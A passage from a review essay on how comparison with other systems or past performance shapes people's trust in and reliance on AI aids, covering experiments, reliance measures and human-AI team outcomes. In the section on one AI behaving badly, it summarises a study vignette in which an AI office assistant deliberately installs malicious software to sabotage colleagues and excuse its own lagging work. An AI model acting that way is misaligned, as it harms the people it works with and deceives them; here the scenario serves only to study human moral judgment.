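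Lopez and colleagues tried giving each aid its own voice. In their experiment, 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms, either by moving sliders or by asking a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. All the aids worked perfectly for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room aid was right only 60% of the time. Students rated their trust in each room's aid from 0 to 100 after each of these two stages.

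| Room | Trust with one voice | Trust with four voices |
|---|---|---|
| Living room (became unreliable) | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| Dining room | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, but with one voice it changed in every room, so Lopez and colleagues classify the one-voice result as system-wide trust. However, trust in the three working aids rose by 18 to 23 points. Spillover would have lowered it, so the rise is in the direction of contrast.

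Contrast may not explain this result, though. Trust of about 46 was very low for aids that had never made a mistake. Students had used them on only about a third of trials, so some ratings may have reflected how little they had tried the aids. In the second stage, students with one assistant used the three working aids on about half of trials, while students with four assistants still used them on about a third, so the students with one assistant saw more successes. Lopez and colleagues rule out this explanation because the number of assistants had no significant effect on use (p = .295), but a non-significant difference can still be real. A third group whose four aids all stayed reliable would show how much trust rises with practice alone.

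In the main experiment of *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008), most of the 329 participants monitored two video feeds from a building search, looking for terrorists, injured civilians and bombs, with a separate adviser for each feed. Good advisers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 75%. Participants had two good advisers, two bad ones or one of each, so Ross could compare a good adviser beside a bad one with an equally good adviser beside another good one. She told participants that their advisers were two people, two identical robots or two different robots.

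Ross predicted that a bad adviser would lower trust in a good one, most of all when the two were identical robots and least when they were human. She found that one adviser's reliability biased trust in the other and reliance on it, but the size and direction of the bias depended on what participants thought the advisers were. Contrast and spillover can therefore both occur in the same task with the same error rates. Lopez and colleagues cite her work as an earlier case of a reliable aid gaining trust from being paired with an unreliable one.

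### When one AI behaves badly

Spillover can also affect people's moral opinion of AI. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants read about an office assistant that was either a person or an AI. In one version, the assistant disrupted its colleagues' work by deliberately installing malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and its group were to do various immoral things.

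The first experiment, with 720 participants, compared chatbot assistants with human personal assistants. One assistant's sabotage raised the immorality rating of chatbot assistants as a group from 2.74 to 3.93 and that of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = .07).

In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the groups were "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general".

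| Rating of the whole group | After neutral behaviour | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Immorality of AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Immorality of humans | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| Moral concern that AIs deserve | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Moral concern that humans deserve | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Both changes for AIs were significant, but neither change for humans was. So a name did not stop one AI's behaviour from damaging the reputation of all AIs. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They speculate that it arises because people see AIs as more alike than humans, but they did not test that explanation.

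"Double standard" describes the change in the ratings but not their level. Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely to behave immorally than humans (3.61 against 4.15). Their ratings of AIs may have changed more because they had more to learn about AIs. People already know that some humans are dishonest, so one more dishonest human assistant barely changes their view. A single case of an AI sabotaging its own office has more effect on someone who has never heard of one. Similarly, in the example at the start of this section, a new mistake barely changes the user's estimate because the user has already seen 20 answers.

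The experiment also asked about AIs as a group, which includes the offender. Bless and Schwarz's theory predicts that people will assimilate their judgment of the group to the offender but contrast a named rival with the offender. Manoli and colleagues named the offender but did not ask about a rival, so their results do not conflict with contrast between two particular systems.

According to Manoli and colleagues, Longoni and colleagues ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people on mistakes in government welfare programmes. They found that an AI's mistake lowered opinions of other AIs with similar jobs more than an official's mistake lowered opinions of other officials. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in four experiments in different settings (*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*). They attribute it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

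That belief explains why people would expect the same AI to repeat its mistake, but not why they would expect a different AI to make it, unless they also think the two work in much the same way. The explanation therefore seems incomplete without something like Manoli and colleagues' idea that AIs all look alike.

### A system compared with its own past

People can also compare a system with its own earlier performance. Contrast would then lead them to trust an improved system more than it deserves and a deteriorated one less. Spillover from the past would instead make old impressions linger.

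In an online experiment at Dalhousie University, 98 people judged whether patterns of coloured squares were mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid. The task was hard because the colours were split 51 to 49. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants knew the aid's accuracy could vary, but they never learned whether an answer had been right.

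Trust in the deteriorating aid fell, though with a delay. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and kept falling as the aid became perfect. If participants had been contrasting the improving aid with its past performance, their trust in it should have risen. Their own accuracy rose with the aid's, which suggests they were still using its advice even as they reported trusting it less.

The lack of feedback can't fully explain this, because users can still notice how often the aid agrees with them. For someone who is right 75% of the time without the aid, agreement should have risen from 50% to 75% as the aid improved. A running average doesn't explain it either, because with the values used earlier for the Beta model, trust in the improving aid should drop steeply in the first block and then recover. Perhaps participants decided early that the aid was unreliable and stopped checking whether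 it had changed.

In a follow-up, another 49 people used an aid that started at 70% accuracy, rose to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that an aid should be reasonably reliable before people start using it. That is plausible, but the 70% group began with less trust than the 50% group, despite having a better aid. The researchers also recruited the two groups for separate experiments, so something other than the starting accuracy may have made them react differently.

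Users of commercial chatbots face a more abrupt change when a company replaces the model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, with GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the old model's manner, and the company soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. The complaints look like a contrast effect, with GPT-4o as the familiar standard, but people may also have been missing something they liked or reacting to real faults in GPT-5. The complaints may not represent users overall, since those who were happy with the change had little reason to comment.

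Public complaints can't separate these causes, but a fairly simple experiment could. Regular users of the old model and newcomers would each estimate how many of the new model's next hundred answers will be right. If the regular users gave lower estimates, contrast with the old model would be a likely reason. If their estimates matched the newcomers' but they liked the new model less, they would be missing the old model without misjudging the new one.

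### Advice from several AIs at once

People can also put the same question to several AIs and compare the answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 348 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend and whether a speed dater wanted a second date. Participants made a prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs and made a final prediction. Each AI was a simple statistical model that got exactly 35 of 50 test cases right, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

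Participants were more accurate with three AIs than with one, but five brought no further improvement. When the AIs nearly all agreed, participants followed them too readily. They did so less when just one AI disagreed, while wide disagreement confused them.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the pull of agreement as pressure to conform, but much of it could be good reasoning. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the AIs make unrelated errors, then

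odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^(majority − minority)

Three AIs that all agree are right 93% of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. Even someone who feels no social pressure should therefore trust that majority no more than they would trust one AI. In a panel of five, a majority of four is right 93% of the time and a majority of three 70%.

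By the same arithmetic, always following the majority would give 78% accuracy with three AIs and 84% with five, so participants should have gained something from the two extra AIs. They may have struggled to combine five explanations. But the models had all learned from the same 500 cases and probably shared many errors, which makes their agreement less informative than the formula implies. Users who treat five similar models as independent will trust them too much when they agree.

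The experiment shows that people's reliance on one AI's answer depends on what other AIs have said about the same question. Because all of the AIs were equally accurate, it could not show whether a less accurate AI makes a more accurate one look better.

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) let 121 participants choose among three AI chatbots. The participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would mean less time with the children, with a response from each chatbot. One chatbot recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and gave reasons that fitted those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons that did not fit. The third gave fitting reasons but recommended the opposite option.

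When participants chose which chatbot they would rather ask, they picked the one with fitting reasons and the opposite recommendation 40% of the time, and each of the others about 30% of the time. Park and colleagues take this to suggest that people seeking advice care more about an adviser's reasons than about its recommendation.

The set of options may have produced some of that lead. Only one of the three chatbots disagreed with the favoured option. Participants who wanted to hear that option recommended could split their choices between the other two, which together got about 60%. Participants might have chosen differently if they had seen only two chatbots at a time. This would be an effect of comparison, but not a contrast effect in the sense used here, because it can change which adviser people pick without changing how good they think each one is.

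The preference also weakened when participants considered delegating tasks to the chatbots. For new tasks, choices shifted by 12.9 percentage points towards the chatbot that matched both their decision and their reasons. The share who wanted none of the three chatbots rose from 12% when the chatbot would give advice to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People who ask for advice can learn from an adviser that disagrees, but they have less reason to let it decide for them.

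### What might decide between contrast and spillover

Spillover may occur when people see systems as one category, and contrast when they see them as separate, but the evidence is mixed. This hypothesis fits the finding that people judge all AIs more harshly after one AI's misconduct. It could also explain why Prahl's forecasters initially used a program less when it had replaced another flawed program than when it had replaced a person. The voice experiment does not fit, because students who heard a single voice had the most reason to see one system, yet their trust moved in the direction of contrast. Four voices produced no detectable change in trust in the working aids.

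How much people know about the second system may matter more. Spillover was clearest in scenarios where participants knew nothing about the other systems, so one failure was the only evidence they had. In the smart home, students could try each aid, read the results and take their time. Lopez and colleagues point out that most experiments that found system-wide trust put participants under time pressure or gave them a hard main task or a second task to do at the same time. Someone who is busy steering a drone may not have enough attention left to track each gauge separately. Experience with the systems would also explain why Lee and Moray's operators, who spent several sessions with the same plant, could keep their trust in each controller separate.

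A reasonable conjecture is that when one system fails, people trust unfamiliar systems less, and trust systems whose good record they can see either more or the same amount. No experiment has varied only what people know about the other systems, and there is much less evidence for contrast between systems than for spillover.

To test the conjecture, an experimenter could have people use a poor chatbot, a good one or none, and then estimate the accuracy of a second chatbot. Before estimating, half of the people in each group would see 20 of the second chatbot's answers marked right or wrong. If the conjecture is right, people who had used the poor chatbot would give lower estimates than people who had used the good one if they had not seen these answers, and higher estimates if they had. Comparing both with people who had used no first chatbot would show whether the poor one or the good one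 had caused the shift. With a 40-point gap in quality between the poor and good chatbots, a k of 0.2 in either direction would move the estimates by 8 points. If estimates within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect that difference four times out of five.

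## What comparison does to trust calibration in human-AI teams

Contrast and spillover both distort people's opinion of a system, but the distortion harms a team only when it changes a decision. In the example from the first section, the aid is right 80% of the time, a weaker user 60% and a stronger user 90%. If each user must choose between always following the aid and never following it, comparing themselves with the aid leads both to the best overall policy, because the weaker user follows it and the stronger one does not.

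The comparison is less helpful if the aid is better at one kind of case and the user at another. Suppose half the cases are logic problems and half are questions about photographs. Each has two possible answers, and within each kind the aid's errors are unrelated to the user's.

| | Logic problems right (of 50) | Photographs right (of 50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 49 | 31 | 80 |
| Stronger user | 43 | 47 | 90 |
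| Weaker user | 25 | 35 | 60 |

Both users should follow the aid on logic and their own judgment on photographs. The stronger user would then get 49 + 47 = 96 cases right, and the weaker one 49 + 35 = 84. If they instead kept to the single policy that works best overall, they would get 6 and 4 fewer cases right, respectively.

Their disagreements with the aid show why they might never notice this.

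| Disagreements | Aid right | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger user, logic | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Stronger user, photographs | 1.9 | 17.9 |
| Weaker user, logic | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| Weaker user, photographs | 9.3 | 13.3 |

If the stronger user keeps a single tally of her disagreements with the aid across all tasks, she finds that she is right more than twice as often as it is, and she stops listening to it. But when they disagree on logic problems, the aid is right eight times as often as she is. The weaker user's tally is 34 to 14 in the aid's favour, so she defers to it even on photographs, where she is more often right.

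### The errors that contrast predicts

A contrast effect should push both users further in the direction they already lean. With a k of 0.2 and a neutral point of 70, the contrast formula predicts that the stronger user will rate the aid 76 and the weaker user will rate it 82, when an accurate rating would be 80. The weaker user therefore overrates the aid, while the stronger user underrates it even though it is right in about 9 of the 10 cases she gets wrong.

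These shifts don't change what either user should do overall, since 76 is still below 90 and 82 is still above 60. They would also be harmless if the users judged each kind of case separately. On logic problems, contrast would lower the stronger user's rating of the aid from 98 to about 95, which is still above her own 86. She loses 6 answers because she judges both kinds of case together. Contrast could do more harm indirectly, since someone who has decided the aid is worse than they are has little reason to look for cases where it is better.

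Researchers have observed only parts of this pattern. In the memory test and the 2016 study that preceded it, an aid's successes raised trust less when users needed them less. Capable users may therefore underestimate an aid's accuracy and miss its corrections, while weak users may overestimate its accuracy and accept its errors, but these are inferences.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Researchers have to look at people's decisions to find out whether such errors do any harm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Ten of the studies take what the review calls the traditional view, which counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. By this measure, participants who were already wrong before the AI agreed with them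 count as over-relying, even though the advice didn't cause their mistake.

Another ten studies use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which leave out cases where the user and the AI agreed at first. In the terms used for the memory test, they are:

relative AI reliance = rescued / (rescued + good advice refused)

relative self-reliance = bad advice refused / (bad advice refused + misled)

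(The remaining two studies ask whether the AI's influence on each decision was beneficial or detrimental.)

A perfect score is 100% on both measures, but nobody can reach it without knowing the answers in advance. If the stronger user in the example follows the best policy for each kind of case, she scores 79% on relative AI reliance and 95% on relative self-reliance. Someone could mistake the 21-point shortfall in relative AI reliance for distrust of the aid.

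Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Their baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. Their benchmark is the highest score that anyone could expect from choosing between the two answers case by case. For the stronger user, the baseline is 90 and the benchmark is 96. They then divide a person's shortfall from the benchmark into two parts:

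- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.
- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it on the wrong cases.

For example, the stronger user should follow the aid in the 28% of their disagreements that are about logic. If she instead follows it in a random 28% of disagreements, her reliance loss is still zero, but she gets only about 87 cases right, fewer than if she had ignored the aid.

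Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their shortfall relative to the ideal decision-maker came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. The ideal decision-maker's performance is hard to estimate when every question is different, and the main estimate is probably too high, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

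If contrast lowers or raises trust in an aid uniformly, it mainly changes how often people follow the aid, so most of the resulting harm should be reliance loss. In that experiment, reliance loss was by far the smaller problem.

Trust ratings show neither kind of loss. Suppose three people with the stronger user's abilities all rate the aid at 76, which is 4 points too low. One ignores it and gets 90 cases right, another follows it on logic and gets 96, and the third follows it at random in 28% of disagreements and gets 87. Their results differ by up to 9 correct answers despite the identical ratings. To measure the loss from a contrast effect, an experimenter would have to change the comparison standard for a randomly chosen group and then compare the groups' decisions. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, researchers recorded an answer before showing the AI's advice, so most researchers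 in this area already collect the necessary data.

### What teams achieve

Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, studied an aid that was much better than most of its users at judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Their 160 American participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 with the verdict of a simulated face recognition system, which was right on 38 of them. The researchers told participants several times in the instructions that the system was 95% accurate.

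Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system, but they would have scored 95% by copying it. On average, they corrected about 1.1 of its 2 errors and overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct verdicts.

Participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves before using it. The larger the gap between the two ratings, the more of their own errors they corrected with its help (a correlation of 0.32), as Lee and Moray's rule would suggest. But the 130 people who said they trusted the system corrected fewer of its errors, 1.06 on average compared with 1.33 for the 30 who did not. Both groups had got about 1.56 of 2 equivalent pairs right without the system's verdict.

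The study also offers a check on the two predicted errors. If people judged the system by contrast with themselves, those who thought they were good at the task should have rated the system lower. With a k of 0.2, the correlation between participants' estimates of their own accuracy and of the system's should have been about −0.2, but it was +0.17. Trust and self-confidence were also positively correlated (0.29), and participants' real ability was not significantly related to either their trust in the system or their estimate of its accuracy. Some people give high numbers to everything, which could hide a small contrast effect, and the stated 95% may have kept the estimates close together. Still, these results don't support the idea that capable users undervalue an aid.

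There is also no sign that weaker users gave the system too much credit. Participants estimated its accuracy at 88% on average, even though they had read that it was 95%. They put their own unaided accuracy at only 64%, so they believed the system was 24 percentage points more accurate than they were, yet they still overruled it.

Fifteen participants reached 100% with the system's help. Carragher and colleagues suggest that some people may be especially well suited to this kind of teamwork, but luck may partly explain their scores. The system made only two errors for them to catch, and the 15 had been about as accurate on their own as the people who scored exactly 95%.

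Many other teams also fail to match their better member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person and the AI.

The second figure depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The team outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

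One of the experiments in the analysis used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, and the results fit this. If the person's and the AI's errors were unrelated, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. The bird teams came close to those limits, but the review teams did not. Someone who gets 55% right in a two-choice task is nearly guessing, so they can have little sense of which of their answers are right.

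The overall pattern is hard to reconcile with the errors that contrast predicts. Weak users with a superior AI fall half a standard deviation short of it, whereas they would follow it nearly always and nearly match it if they gave it far too much credit. The teams that gain are those in which strong users work with an inferior AI, and they would gain little if the users badly undervalued it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) also cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance. Contrast may still affect these teams, but other influences must be stronger.

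More capable AI has not closed the gap. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and its October 2026 results cover 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because few researchers test the AI by itself. Teams in which people and AI divided the work came closer to outperforming both, as the two-user example would suggest. However, this comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

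People working with an AI can outperform it even when it does better than they do alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the legal requirements of default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant fails to respond. Unassisted people did worse than the assistant on every requirement, but people using it generally did better than either alone. Reviewers caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

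### Remedies that work case by case

Telling people how they score against the aid, teaching them to assess themselves and making a system seem less human all mainly affect how people compare themselves with the aid overall. In the two-user example, the users already had that comparison right but lost points on particular kinds of case. Remedies for such case-specific losses have a mixed record. Of the studies they reviewed, Raees and Papangelis list seven with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect.

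Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated the user's and the AI's chances of being right on each case. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from facts such as age and occupation. After 20 predictions, a program worked out the rules each participant seemed to be using, and the participant corrected them. For each new case, the program applied those rules to ten similar cases with known answers and used the results to estimate the participant's chance of being right.

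The researchers then tested three ways of using the estimates on 20 further cases, with 289 participants in five groups. The AI was right on 70% of the cases.

| Condition | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer with its confidence | 72.0% |
| Both estimates displayed with the AI's answer | 75.8% |
| User answers before seeing the AI's answer if she is likelier to be right | 76.7% |
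| AI's answer hidden, but not its explanation, if the user is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Showing the AI's confidence did not improve accuracy, while using both estimates raised it by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Only the condition in which users sometimes had to answer first was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence (p = .027, against .078 for each of the others). Participants improved mostly by resisting wrong advice, and they accepted correct advice about as often as before.

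People did not always believe the estimates. Of the 59 who saw them displayed, 19 said they followed whichever figure was higher, 15 said they ignored them, and 14 doubted that the system could judge their ability. The other two methods avoid this problem by changing what users see and when, so users don't have to accept a number. But these methods also take some control away from the user, and do so wrongly whenever the estimate is wrong.

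Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to improve the user's own estimate instead. They used the same kind of income task and measured how closely people's stated confidence matched their accuracy. In a study of 241 people working without AI, they compared three methods with a control group. Listing reasons an answer might be wrong and getting feedback on past confidence both brought confidence closer to accuracy, but betting on answers did not. Participants found listing reasons mentally demanding, so the researchers chose feedback for the final study.

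In that study, 57 people first made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they had been right, overconfident or underconfident. Another 60 had no such session. Everyone then made predictions with an AI that showed its confidence. The group with feedback more often chose the more confident prediction, whether their own or the AI's. They rejected good advice less often and made more accurate final decisions, but they did not accept bad advice any less often.

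The feedback session also gave that group 20 extra practice cases with correct answers, so its members may have become better at predicting incomes. Under the traditional measures that Ma and colleagues used, better unaided answers look like better reliance. Giving the other group the same amount of practice with correct answers, but no comments on confidence, would have isolated the effect of calibration.

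A further problem for users of general-purpose chatbots is that the same system may be excellent at one task and poor at the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about images. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar trials, 60% of the travel trials and 90% of the image trials. On each trial, participants either gave their own answer or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer.

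Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task expecting the AI to be 10 points more accurate began the next expecting it to be about 3 points more accurate. The researchers treat any carryover as irrational. That seems too strict, since a system's performance on one task can indicate its general quality, although in this experiment it was uninformative.

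Participants also learned slowly, changing their estimates by about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects an AI to get 75% of grammar questions right, and holds that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers. After seeing the AI get 3 of 10 right, she should lower her estimate to 52.5%, but at half that rate she would lower it only to about 64%.

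This experiment is also a better test of Lee and Moray's rule than the event-planning study, because participants rated the AI and themselves on the same 100-point scale. A 10-point increase in the AI's expected accuracy multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence divided them by about 1.17. The two effects are nearly equal and opposite, as the rule requires. An inflated belief carried over from another task should therefore lead directly to misplaced delegation.

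The researchers propose showing reliability separately for each task, keeping a visible count of answers that proved correct, and giving new users representative examples. They did not test these ideas, but other research suggests they could work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that teams are more likely to outperform both members after training on each member's strengths and weaknesses. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2019 study in which a better understanding of an AI's strengths improved results even though the AI was no more accurate.

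### When the system far exceeds its user

All of these remedies rely on the user's own answer as a guide to whether the system is right, and it becomes a poorer guide as the system improves. The table shows the chance that an aid that is 95% accurate is right on a two-choice question when the user agrees with it and when the user disagrees, assuming that their errors are unrelated.

| User's accuracy | Aid right if user agrees | Aid right if user disagrees |
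|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 68% |
| 60% | 97% | 93% |
| 50% (guessing) | 95% | 95% |

A user who is right 90% of the time should check a case again when the aid disagrees with her. A disagreement gives a user who is right 60% of the time almost no information, and if she also never learns the correct answers, she has to judge the aid by something else.

Guo and colleagues found that in Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from knowing the participants' answers. Nobody could have expected those teams to outperform the AI, whatever the participants thought of it.

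The best way to judge a system's answer is to compare it with the correct answer, once that is known, rather than with one's own. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people relied more on an accurate language model than an inaccurate one only if they learned the correct answers. Someone who can't check the current case can still look at the system's record on past cases with known outcomes. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants who saw the AI's overall accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw highlighted words as an explanation. But knowing a system's accuracy isn't always enough, since the face-matching participants knew it and still overturned correct verdicts.

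The system's own confidence can be shown even when the outcome is unknown. It can be informative if it matches the system's accuracy, but displaying it did not improve decisions in either of the income experiments that tested this. People can also compare the system with other AI systems. Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the interventions with positive effects, although agreement between systems that make the same mistakes is weak evidence that they are right.

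Seeing a system's alternative answers may not help people catch its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

Breaking a judgement into smaller parts looks more promising. A person who can't match a system on the whole task may still be able to check one step of it. The reviewers of default judgments worked through separate legal requirements and caught most of the assistant's errors, even though they were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement when working alone. The study did not compare this with reviewing each judgment as a whole, so something else may explain the result, such as the kind of errors the assistant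 made.
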